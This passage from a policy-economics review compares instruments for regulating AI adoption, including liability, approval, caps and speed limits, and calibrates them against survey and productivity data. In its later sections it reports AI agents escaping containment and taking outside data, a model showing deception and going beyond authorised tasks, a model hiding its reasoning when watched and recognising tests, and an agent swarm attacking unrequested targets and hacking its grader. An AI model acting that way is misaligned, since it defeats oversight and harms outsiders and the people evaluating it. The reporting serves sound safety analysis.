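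This result depends on the developer being able to pay. Suppose a product earns 10 and has a 10 percent chance of doing harm worth 200 to other people. The expected harm is 20, so society is better off without it. A developer with unlimited liability would expect to lose 10 and would not release it. If the law limits the payment to what the product earned, the developer expects to pay only 1 and keep 9, so it releases the product. If the product were instead certain to do harm worth 20, the developer would have to pay all 10 it earned and would have no reason to release it. Limited liability therefore weakens the charge most when harm is unlikely but enormous.

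### Charging for expected harm in advance

A charge on expected harm avoids this problem. In the same example, the developer would owe 20 before release, or 10 if payments are limited to what it earns. It would make no profit in either case and would also share in the harm, so it would not release the product. The limit on payments causes no problem here because it affects only products that society would not want released.

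Guerreiro and colleagues nevertheless consider charges in advance impractical, mainly because developers and regulators disagree about the risks. Their algebra supports a narrower objection, because the developer's optimism affects only how it counts its own share of the harm. Suppose a product brings its users 100 in total and could harm 100 people equally, including the developer. The regulator expects total harm of 120, and the developer expects 40. A charge in advance uses the regulator's estimate for the other 99 people, which comes to 118.8. This exceeds the benefit of 100, so the developer decides against release, as the regulator would wish.

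A charge after the harm works much worse, even with unlimited liability, because the developer uses its own estimate for all 100 people. It expects to pay about 40 and releases the product. To correct this, the regulator would have to add a surcharge of 80, the difference between the two estimates. The formula in the 2024 revision of the paper adds the difference for only one person, which is not enough to change the decision. A surcharge based on the developer's beliefs also gives the developer a reason to pretend to be pessimistic, because it could avoid the 80 by claiming to expect harm of 120.

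Disagreement between the regulator and the developer causes more trouble for advance charges at the design stage. Suppose a system costs 20 to develop and will be worth 50 if tests show it to be safe, and nothing otherwise. The regulator thinks there is a 30 percent chance that it will prove safe, so it expects a loss of 5. The developer thinks the chance is 80 percent and expects a gain of 20, so it builds the system. The later charge can stop an unsafe release, but it can't recover what the developer spent.

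Another difficulty is political. A developer might have to pay a large sum for harm that never happens.

### Testing followed by approval

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore turn to a policy like the one for new medicines, in which the regulator decides whether a product needs a trial and then whether to approve it. The regulator compares the users' benefit with the expected harm to everyone. If 100 people would share the harm, an unregulated developer would skip the trial even when the expected harm was up to 100 times what society should accept. Under the approval policy, the regulator makes the right decisions about testing and approving each finished product, given what it knows.

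The developer still chooses what to build, and its choice may not be the best one for society. Suppose it can build a modest system that gives users benefits worth 60 and does harm worth 10, or an ambitious one that gives them benefits worth 70 and does harm worth 30. Society would gain 50 from the modest system and 40 from the ambitious one. The developer can charge users for their full benefit but bears only a hundredth of the harm, so it earns 59.9 from the first and 69.7 from the second. It builds the ambitious system, and the regulator approves it because a gain of 40 is better than no gain.

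The regulator could try to prevent this by announcing that it will approve only the modest system. But if the developer built the ambitious one anyway, the regulator would have to give up a gain of 40 to keep its word. A developer who expects the regulator to approve the ambitious system in the end will ignore the announcement. Economists call such a policy time-inconsistent, because the regulator would later want to abandon it even if nothing unexpected happened.

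Guerreiro and colleagues show that a society that tests systems carefully before approving them can prefer a more novel system than an unregulated developer would build. Suppose a system is equally likely to bring a benefit of 50 or cause a catastrophe. Releasing it untested would be a terrible gamble. If a small trial can reveal which it would do, society can reject it if it is dangerous, so the system is worth 25 on average.

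Their main model assumes that even a tiny trial is informative. In a version where small trials reveal very little, an unregulated developer releases the product either to everyone or to no one. The regulator's job also gets harder if users overlook harm to themselves, such as manipulation or loss of self-control, because the price they are willing to pay then overstates the benefit. The regulator also needs the staff and computing power to evaluate the products. Guerreiro and colleagues cite a 2024 count in which industry alone had built 71 large AI models and governments only 2.

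### Regulating firms that know more

A developer may learn much more while building a system than an approval agency learns from its own trials. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, ask what a regulator can do if it doesn't know what kind of evidence the firm will see. In their model, the firm raises the level of a technology in steps it can never undo. At any point, the firm wants to go at least as far as society would with the same information.

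Better information for the firm can make society worse off. Suppose the next step brings 10 to the firm and 10 to society if the technology is safe. If it is harmful, the firm loses 20 and society loses 100. The firm takes the step if it puts the chance of harm below 33 percent, but society benefits on average only if the chance is below 9 percent. At an initial estimate of 40 percent, the firm stops. Suppose it then gets a test that sometimes proves the harm and otherwise lowers the estimate to 30 percent. Six times out of seven the test finds nothing and the firm goes ahead, so the test raises society's expected loss from zero to about 20. Koh and Sanguanmoo call it weak optimism when the firm is confident enough to continue but society would still want it to stop.

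The regulator looks for the policy with the best worst-case guarantee. For each policy, it works out what society would get if the firm's knowledge developed in the most unfortunate way. The policy that does best by this test has a fixed fee for taking part, no further charge as development proceeds, and a hard cap on the level.

The proof compares every possible firm with one that learns nothing. The regulator can't guarantee more than it would get from an uninformed firm, because the firm might be uninformed. With the fee and the cap, an uninformed firm goes to the cap, which the regulator has placed at the best level given what it knows. An informed firm may stop earlier, but only after news so bad that it wants to stop despite its greater appetite for the technology, and society then wants to stop too. In every other case the informed firm also goes to the cap, so private information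 can only help society under this policy.

A charge on each step would weaken this argument, because a firm might then stop to save money when society would prefer it to continue. But without a cap, society's losses may have no limit. Suppose that at each step the firm continues only if the chance of harm is a quarter of what it accepted at the step before, while the damage to society from a harmful technology grows fivefold. Society's expected loss still grows by a quarter with each step. A tax proportional to the level doesn't solve this problem, but one that rises steeply enough does, and a hard cap is the extreme case of a steep tax.

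The cap also blocks some good projects. If the firm learns that the chance of harm is only 1 percent, the next step would bring society an expected 8.9. The regulator can't learn this by asking, since a firm that believes the chance is 30 percent would give the same answer. It can raise the cap only when its own evidence improves. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive cap, which moves with the regulator's belief alone, again gives the best guarantee. A regulator with good researchers of its own can therefore allow faster progress when the technology is safe.

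### A speed limit that the regulator will keep

In their 2026 paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo add time to the model, so that evidence comes both from scaling up the technology and from waiting. The two can interact, as when a side effect of early use becomes visible only years later. Their speed limit is a cap on scale for each date, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast it would scale up the technology if it ran the project itself with only its own information. The firm may go slower at no charge but may not go faster.

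In Gans's example with irreversible adoption and a 30 percent chance of harm, the speed limit would cap adoption in the first period at 59 percent of the sectors, which is the best first step. The cap would then rise to 100 percent if no harm appeared and stay at 59 percent if it did. Without the limit, a firm that bore only half the damage would adopt everywhere at once, giving society an expected value of 0.19. The limit raises that to at least 0.28.

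The result requires that nobody can scale the technology back and that the firm is more willing to take risks than society. More willing here means that the firm's payoff is a convex function of society's, so the firm gives more weight to gains relative to losses than society does. Suppose society gains 10 if the technology is safe and loses 10 if it is harmful, while the firm gains 20 or loses 5. If neither can learn more about the risk, society should hold back once the chance of harm passes 50 percent, but the firm does so only above 80 percent.

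The proof relies on this difference. A firm may stay below the limit because it has bad news, or because it wants to remain small in case bad news comes later. In both cases it gives up possible gains to avoid possible losses. Since the firm overvalues those gains and undervalues those losses, a delay that is worthwhile for the firm is also worthwhile for society. Koh and Sanguanmoo show this for the last date and then work backwards to the first. The speed limit therefore gives the best guarantee whatever the firm learns, and for any firm with this kind of appetite for risk. The regulator doesn't need to know the firm's payoffs, and there is no participation fee because the 2026 model does not count revenue as a benefit.

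The speed limit is also time-consistent, meaning that the regulator would never have a reason to replace it later. Other rules can lack this property for several reasons. A firm might slow down or hurry to influence the next rule, much as customers put off buying when they expect a price cut. The firm's behaviour might rule out the danger that justified a strict rule. Or the technology might already have grown so much that the regulator no longer wants to carry out an earlier threat.

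Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other time-consistent rule gives the same guarantee. Any rule with this guarantee must have the same cap and let firms reach it without a net charge. It could still penalize firms that stop short of the cap, but the regulator would later want to remove that penalty because it pushes firms to scale up when they would rather stop. Removing every such penalty, from the last date back to the first, leaves the plain speed limit. This part of the proof assumes a finite number of possible scales.

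The same rule works if waiting also gives people time to make the technology safer, as long as the regulator includes that benefit when it sets the caps. It works less well if users can easily drop the technology, because slowing down then does little to keep that option open, and a full trial may be best. If customers receive most of the benefits, a firm may be more cautious than is best for society, and a cap can't make it go faster. The model also has only one firm, so it leaves out the races described in the previous section.

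### Comparing the instruments

| Instrument | What the regulator has to know | What it has to enforce | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax for each sector | Social and private damages by sector, the hazard rate, irreversibility and growth | Payment by every user | A wrong rate moves a sector's adoption date |
| Single tax | How damages vary, and whether private and social damages rise together | Payment by every user | It holds back safe sectors along with harmful ones |
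| Sandbox | Which sectors could do the most harm, and when the risk is low enough | A ban in those sectors | It bars the wrong sector |
| Charge after harm | The harm done and who caused it | Payment by a firm that may be bankrupt | Firms gamble on rare disasters |
| Testing and approval | Benefits and harms of each product | No release without permission | Developers build systems that are too risky |
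| Speed limit | Society's gains and losses at each scale, and what evidence to expect | A cap on scale | It blocks safe progress until the regulator learns more |

In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, a regulator that is moderately wrong about damages loses surprisingly little of the expected gain. True damages in the social media sector are 5. If the regulator believes they are 2.5, both its tax and its sandbox date let the platforms in around year 32 instead of year 43, which loses 4 percent of the expected gain from that sector. If it believes they are 10, it delays the platforms until year 54 and loses 3 percent. Both figures are averages, and a disaster soon after a premature release would cause a far larger loss.

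A tax has an advantage over a ban if the firm knows more about its own productivity than the regulator does. Suppose the technology produces 10 percent more in social media than the regulator thinks, so that platforms should adopt in year 37. The tax formula does not include this productivity, so a taxed firm would still choose the right date. A ban until year 43 would lose about 1 percent of the expected gain, which is much less than getting the order of adoption right is worth in this economy.

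The case for a cap over a tax is stronger if damage can grow with scale faster than firms become careful. A modest error in a tax may then lead to an unlimited loss, while a cap set at the wrong level still limits the scale. How much is lost by capping a safe technology depends on how soon the regulator learns that it is safe. Koh and Sanguanmoo judge that the 2023 call for a pause on large AI experiments now seems premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and scaling has taught people a great deal.

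Caps have a practical advantage if scale is easy to observe. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) suggest the number of calculations used to train a model as one possible measure of scale. This measure becomes less reliable if developers learn to get more capability from the same amount of computing.

In the speed-limit model, the penalty for exceeding the cap is infinite, so no firm tries. Real fines are limited by what a firm can pay, and a firm that expects an enormous prize might accept that risk. Because nobody can reverse the scaling afterwards, a regulator would have to stop it in advance, for example by withholding a licence or access to computing power. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limits and how anyone would enforce them.

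## Putting numbers on the models for AI

The dates in Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration depend mainly on seven inputs, and Acemoglu and Lensman give a basis for only four of them. They acknowledge that the values are extremely uncertain.

| Input | Value in the 2024 paper | Basis given |
|---|---|---|
| Growth with the old technology | 2% a year | Trend growth in developed economies |
| Extra growth with the new one | 0.6 or 1.8 points a year | A 2023 forecast for AI and other automation |
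| Discount rate | 4% a year | A risk-free interest rate of 4% |
| Initial belief that it is harmful | 20% | Twice the median in a 2022 survey |
| Average time to a disaster | 20 years | None |
| Damages | 1 to 5 times a sector's output | None |
| Irreversibility | 50% | None |

### Growth in output

US productivity figures do not yet show a clear gain of 0.6 percentage points a year, let alone 1.8. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* puts long-run average growth at about 2 percent.

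Some economists believe that productivity growth doubled in 2025 and that the gains from AI are starting to arrive (Ma 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* disagrees, arguing that measured growth of about 2.5 percent no longer looks like a technology boom once adjusted for how intensively firms were using their capacity.

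Spending on AI has a more visible effect than its use. In *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*, Lichtenberg (2025) reported a calculation by the Harvard economist Jason Furman that the US economy, excluding data centres and information technology, hardly grew in the first half of 2025. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), Furman estimated that building data centres had so far raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, since most of the money goes on imports. Including the accompanying stock market boom raises the estimate to 0.6 percent.

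That 0.6 percent matches the lower growth figure in the model only by coincidence. It is a rise in the level of output from building and spending, whereas the model's figure is a gain from using AI that recurs every year. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". If AI added only 0.1 points a year, there would be so little to gain from taking the risk that the first sector should adopt in year 40 and the last in year 65, both about 22 years later than in the illustration.

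### Growth in capability

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this length had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. In November 2026, METR reported that it was doubling about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours.

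At that pace, the length grows tenfold in a year. This overstates how fast the new technology's quality grows, because a task that takes ten times as long is not worth ten times as much, and someone has to check the work of a model that fails half the time. Output also depends on the work AI does not do. If AI took over a quarter of all working hours at no cost, the same people could produce at most a third more. If quality did grow tenfold in a year, its growth rate would be far above any plausible discount rate, and the threshold formula would give no answer.

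Capability may predict damage better than output does. An attacker can often try again, so a program that breaks into a system half the time will almost certainly succeed within ten independent attempts, but a program that got a company's accounts right only half the time would be useless. Potential damage could therefore grow faster than output, which would justify much longer delays than those in the main illustration.

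### The chance of a disaster

Acemoglu and Lensman took a median survey estimate of about 10 percent for existential risk and doubled it to allow for lesser harms. The research group AI Impacts, which ran that survey, questioned researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives a median of 10 percent and a mean of 18.3 percent for human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, compared with a median of 5 percent in 2023.

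The newest survey therefore supports the 10 percent, but there is no evidence for or against the doubling. Answers also varied widely around the median. About half of the respondents gave at least 10 percent, and a quarter gave at least 25 percent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that answers in the 2023 survey ranged from 0 to 100 percent.

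Only a tenth of the researchers invited in 2024 responded. Worried people may be more likely to take part, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that in 2023, respondents who had thought little about the subject gave the same median as everyone else. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues AI Impacts sampled.

The wording of a question also affects the answers. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, depending on how the question was worded. Wording has a much larger effect on dates. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042, but an even chance that every occupation would be fully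 automated only by 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the choice of whom to ask. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of around 50 percent when organisers put nearly the same question about extinction to the audience of a public event at Harvard. That audience had chosen to attend, and it picked from ranges instead of writing a number.

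Other surveys cover smaller disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed a panel of experts in May and June 2026. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study, 272 experts rated 24 risks, saw one another's reasoning and revised their answers.

| Event | Source | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar loss of power | AI Impacts survey, 2024 | 10% |
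| AI kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100, rapid progress | Forecasting Research Institute | 10% |
| The same, slow progress | Forecasting Research Institute | 2% |
| AI causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute | 62% |
| Over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses by 2030 | *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Over 10% for each of 18 risks |

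The Delphi figures look much more alarming than the others. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 25 percent chance that the first event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage would come by 2031, assuming one ever comes, which implies an overall chance of about 16 percent. If the 18 Delphi risks each had a 10 percent chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85 percent. The panels could agree only if the same few events accounted for most of the 18 risks. The Delphi definition is also broader in one respect, because it includes civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

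None of these surveys covers the disaster in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. A loss of $100 billion is less than a thousandth of the world's yearly output, whereas in the model each stuck sector does damage worth at least its whole output every year. Extinction is far worse than anything in the model. The 20 percent refers to a disaster between these two in severity, and nobody has asked experts about it.

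Past accuracy does not show whose estimate to use. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters (people with a proven record of good forecasts) did about as well as subject experts on 38 short-term questions. AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade not unreasonable but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

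People who agree on the danger can still disagree about how fast AI should be developed. In the 2024 survey, 34 percent of researchers said faster development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, and 34 percent said slower.

### When a disaster would come

The model's 20-year average wait has no source, but forecasts for different dates give a rough idea of the wait. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel thinks that if AI progresses rapidly, the chance of a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity is 1 percent by 2030, 5 percent by 2050 and 10 percent by 2100. All three figures fit an eventual chance of 13 percent and a hazard rate of 2 percent a year, which would make the average wait 50 years.

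With those two inputs and everything else unchanged, adoption would run from year 9 to year 39, instead of from year 18 to year 43 as in the illustration. The smaller harms seem likely to come sooner. The panel estimated that if an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage happens by 2050, there is a 50 percent chance that the first one happens by 2035. This fits a hazard rate of about 4 percent.

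Some people who work on AI safety expect the worst harms much earlier. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10 percent. At a hazard rate of 5 percent a year, this would imply an eventual chance above 25 percent. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that the researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. In the model, a disaster that is likely and imminent justifies a strict but short wait.

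### Damages and irreversibility

No one has measured the harm that a sector's use of AI could do as a multiple of the sector's output. Cybercrime losses are a very partial substitute. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly, growth of 14 or 22 percent a year. These totals include crime that involves no AI, and even $70 billion is a tiny share of US output. Still, the forecasts suggest that this kind of damage will grow much faster than the 2.6 or 3.8 percent in the illustration.

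Experts can at least rank sectors by how much they could suffer from AI. The Delphi panel judged information and national security to be the most exposed, closely followed by finance and insurance. A regulator designing a sandbox, however, needs sectors ranked by how much harm their use of AI could do to others.

The evidence is weakest for irreversibility. Acemoglu and Lensman raise the possibility that schools cannot remove chatbots, but they don't document a case. Developers can withdraw an AI model that runs on their own servers. On June 12, 2026, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models that were already public. But if a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that a user needs to run it, nobody can recall the copies.

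When access to one AI model is cut off, users may just switch to another, so a cutoff does not show that a sector can return to its old technology. A firm that has dismissed its translators or stopped training junior programmers might be unable to go back even if every AI system were easy to switch off. Nobody has measured how often firms or schools that gave up AI returned to their old way of working. The figure could be anywhere from near zero to near 100 percent, and it surely differs between sectors.

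### What tests and use have revealed

Some tests have been reassuring. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. The trial is good evidence about novices using mid-2025 models, but weak evidence about experts or the far more capable models of late 2026. Developers may replace a model before a careful trial of it is finished.

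Benchmarks become outdated in a similar way. METR wrote in January that even its updated collection had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not complete, and it has since added harder ones.

Much of the most useful evidence stays inside companies. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of Anthropic based on internal data. METR estimated that the company's AI models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers. There may be good reasons for this secrecy, but in terms of the models of adoption, it means that only the company and its assessor can revise their beliefs using the evidence itself. The rest of society has to rely on what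 they report.

Testing can also cause harm. Information Age's *'Superhuman' AI agents are actively stealing your data* describes a test at OpenAI in which AI agents got around the controls meant to contain them and took data from two other companies. This makes the distinction between learning in a laboratory and learning by use less clear, because some of the harm from the test fell on outsiders.

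Acemoglu and Lensman's model leaves out near misses like this one, which should raise the estimated probability that the technology is harmful without settling the question. If near misses were three times as likely with a harmful technology as with a safe one, one near miss would raise that probability from 20 to 43 percent, reversing the decline from more than two decades without a disaster. Nobody knows the right ratio for any of the incidents so far.

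### Which inputs matter most

Each entry in the table gives the years in which the first and last sectors adopt if no disaster occurs, for different initial beliefs and degrees of irreversibility. The years come from the threshold formula, with growth of 2.6 percent and everything else as in the 2024 illustration.

| Initial belief | 10% get stuck | 25% get stuck | 50% get stuck | All get stuck |
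|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 to 2 | 1 to 5 | 2 to 9 | 3 to 14 |
| 5% | 2 to 9 | 4 to 16 | 7 to 24 | 12 to 32 |
| 10% | 4 to 15 | 7 to 24 | 12 to 32 | 17 to 42 |
| 20% | 6 to 22 | 12 to 34 | 18 to 43 | 25 to 53 |
| 50% | 13 to 39 | 23 to 53 | 32 to 64 | 41 to 75 |

Full adoption comes anywhere from year 2 to year 75. Halving the believed probability that AI is dangerous from 20 to 10 percent brings it forward by 11 years, and halving irreversibility from 50 to 25 percent brings it forward by 9. Making AI easier to remove would therefore speed up safe adoption almost as much as halving the danger, and may be easier for a government to do.

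The next table varies one input at a time. The ranges are judgments about what is plausible, and a wider range would have a larger effect.

| Input | Range | Full adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Initial belief | 1% to 50% | year 9 to year 64 |
| Highest damages | 2 to 50 times output | year 29 to year 81 |
| Discount rate | 3% to 7% | year 28 to year 61 |
| Irreversibility | 10% to 100% | year 22 to year 53 |
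| Hazard rate | 1% to 20% | year 21 to year 51 |
| Extra growth | 0.1 to 1.8 points | year 41 to year 65 |

The belief and the damages matter most, and the evidence on both is poor. Growth, which economists can measure best, has the smallest effect on the date of full adoption over this range, though it matters more for the date of first adoption.

Whether adoption should be gradual depends on the numbers. If the new technology starts with a lead of about 35 percent instead of none, every sector should adopt it immediately when the initial probability of disaster is below about 3 percent. In this case, the Forecasting Research Institute panel's figures for rapid AI progress imply that 57 percent of sectors should adopt immediately and the rest over the next 14 years. Its figures for slow progress imply an eventual chance of catastrophe of under 3 percent, so all sectors should adopt immediately.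 Both results assume damages of no more than five times output, which is too low for an event that kills a tenth of humanity.

Underestimating the probability of disaster loses more than overestimating it. A planner who uses 20 percent when the right figure is 5 adopts too late and loses between 4 and 5 percent of the expected gain. If she uses 5 percent when the right figure is 20, she adopts too early and loses 11 percent. With the 35 percent head start, the losses are 8 and 21 percent. A planner who cannot choose between two such estimates should therefore lean towards the higher one, at least if the damages are as large as Acemoglu and Lensman assume.

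The belief, hazard rate and discount rate affect the order of adoption much less than they affect the dates. If sectors are otherwise alike, the least harmful should adopt first, whatever those three values are. Among sectors with equal gains and equal potential damage, those that can most easily reverse adoption should go first. A regulator can apply both rules without knowing the probability of a disaster, but it must know which sectors are dangerous and which could reverse adoption.

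## What AI policies do to speed and to learning

An AI policy can slow the training of new models, a company's own use of them in research, their release to the public, or their use in particular sectors. Judging a policy using models of technology adoption requires knowing which of these steps it delays, what people will learn while it is in force, and whether anyone could undo the delayed step.

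Acemoglu and Lensman's planner decides only how widely to use a technology, which improves at the same rate regardless. Many AI proposals would instead slow the improvement without restricting use. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (80,000 Hours, 2026) points out that if companies stopped building more powerful AI tomorrow, people could still use today's chatbots as before. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, on the blog thezvi, includes the observation that almost everyone who signed a recent letter in favour of "pacing" AI wants better chatbots, doctors and science, but not superintelligence in 2027.

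Pausing development therefore gives up less than waiting in the central model, because sectors keep the gains they already have. A pause does not address harm from existing systems, but it would give researchers time to study one version before the next replaced it, so a clean record would be better evidence of safety.

### The 2023 call for a pause

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It proposed that labs and outside experts use the time to write shared safety protocols, and that governments impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. No leading lab announced such a pause.

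Waiting alone would have taught people little. With a hazard rate of 5 percent a year, six months without a disaster lowers the probability that a technology is harmful from 20 to 19.6 percent. The pause would have been worthwhile mainly if the protocols had made later systems safer or research had exposed their dangers.

Koh and Sanguanmoo think the letter now looks premature, partly because there has been no significant harm since. This is weak evidence, because at the same hazard rate, 86 percent of harmful technologies would also go three years without a disaster. Their other reason, that building larger systems has taught people a great deal, is more persuasive.

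Anthropic's chief executive also thinks a pause made little sense at the time, but for a different reason. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers would have had nothing suitable to study. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He believes researchers can learn so much from today's models that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This amounts to a claim that safety research has become much more productive, which Gan calls a reason for optimism but not a number that a regulator can rely on.

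### The EU's rules for particular uses

The EU AI Act of 2024 is closer to the central model because it regulates AI mainly by how people use it. It has banned a few uses, such as social scoring, since February 2025. It permits high-risk uses, including screening job applicants and grading pupils, if the provider manages the risks, documents the system and makes human oversight possible. Chatbot providers must tell users they are talking to a machine. Most other uses carry no new duties.

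The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of the high-risk rules. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until technical standards were ready, but no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, with stricter ones for the most powerful models.

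Under the high-risk rules, a provider can sell its system as soon as it meets the conditions, whereas Acemoglu and Lensman's sandbox would bar sectors from adopting the technology until a set date. The rules therefore slow adoption only by the time and money that compliance takes, and mostly in the uses that legislators consider dangerous. Less dangerous uses thus tend to come first, which is roughly the optimal order in the model. But the legislators' ranking of uses does not always match the model's. A system that grades pupils is high-risk, but a chatbot that does their homework generally is not, although schools may find the chatbot harder to remove.

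The Act also provides for learning by use. Providers of high-risk systems must monitor them after sale and report serious incidents. In the EU's own sandboxes, companies develop and test systems under a regulator's supervision. The Act as adopted required each member state to have at least one sandbox by August 2026. A company that follows its agreed sandbox plan in good faith is exempt from fines but remains liable for any damage.

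Providers may also test many high-risk systems in real conditions, but only if people can reverse or disregard the systems' decisions. This limits trials to cases where adoption is easy to undo, which is where Gans's case for early use is strongest. Trials can normally last up to six months, with one extension of the same length. A six-month trial can reveal harms that appear quickly, such as unfair rejections of job applicants, but would probably miss a slow loss of skill among teachers or staff.

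### Holding back a finished model

Companies can also build a model and release it slowly. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages, from a small version in February 2019 to the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) describes the worry about GPT-2 as quaint in hindsight. But nobody can take back a model once its weights are public, and given what people knew at the time, delaying the full model by nine months was a small sacrifice.

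Anthropic held back its model Mythos from February to June 2026. According to techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei has said that the company probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. Such a delay protects the public from misuse, but the company can still use the model internally to build its successor.

Many developers tie their decisions to risk thresholds, levels of capability or danger at which they promise stronger safeguards. These thresholds resemble Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive cap because the restrictions depend on the evidence. But here the company sets the threshold, judges whether a model has crossed it, and can change the rule. In its amended securities filing of November 2026, Anthropic said that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what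 it had observed from current models. Acting on a forecast makes sense if a harm could leave no time to react, but outsiders then have to trust the company's forecast.

80,000 Hours notes that since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. The threat of relaxing them could help sustain restraint, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, if companies could see each other's work. Otherwise, the clause makes it easier for one company's recklessness to spread.

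Sometimes a company's tests stop a release altogether. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI learned this while it could still withhold the model, and customers waited only until November for a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

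Tests of an Astra model that OpenAI did release were less conclusive. OpenAI had paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that the model was extremely good at hacking. According to 80,000 Hours, the model could detect about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe.

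If a test had a 50 percent chance of detecting a harmful model, a clean result would lower the probability of harm from 20 to 11 percent. If a harmful model could recognise half of such tests and behaved well in those, a clean result would lower the probability only to 16 percent.

### Anthropic's six weeks and fourteen days

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company is handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems. If this went far enough, a system could design and develop its own successor without human help, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. In September 2026, Amodei gave the resulting acceleration as one of two reasons for pacing AI. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their performance. He fears that a similarly misaligned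 but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with nearly the same access as employees, and Anthropic immediately committed to doing this. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and speed, and governments to seek agreements with authoritarian states.

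*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable but argues for slowing down. Amodei wants laws that require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and that limit both self-improvement and the overall pace of development. To limit self-improvement, he suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones, and that a regulator be able to lengthen the wait. This resembles Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit, but it restricts how companies use a new model in research rather than how far they may scale it up.

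Anthropic also took two steps by itself. It delayed its next model's pretraining (the initial stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by then. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later models' capabilities.

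The AI Futures Project estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the forecasters think this is slightly too low (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is small because research continues during the delay, so the company can start its training run later but with better methods.

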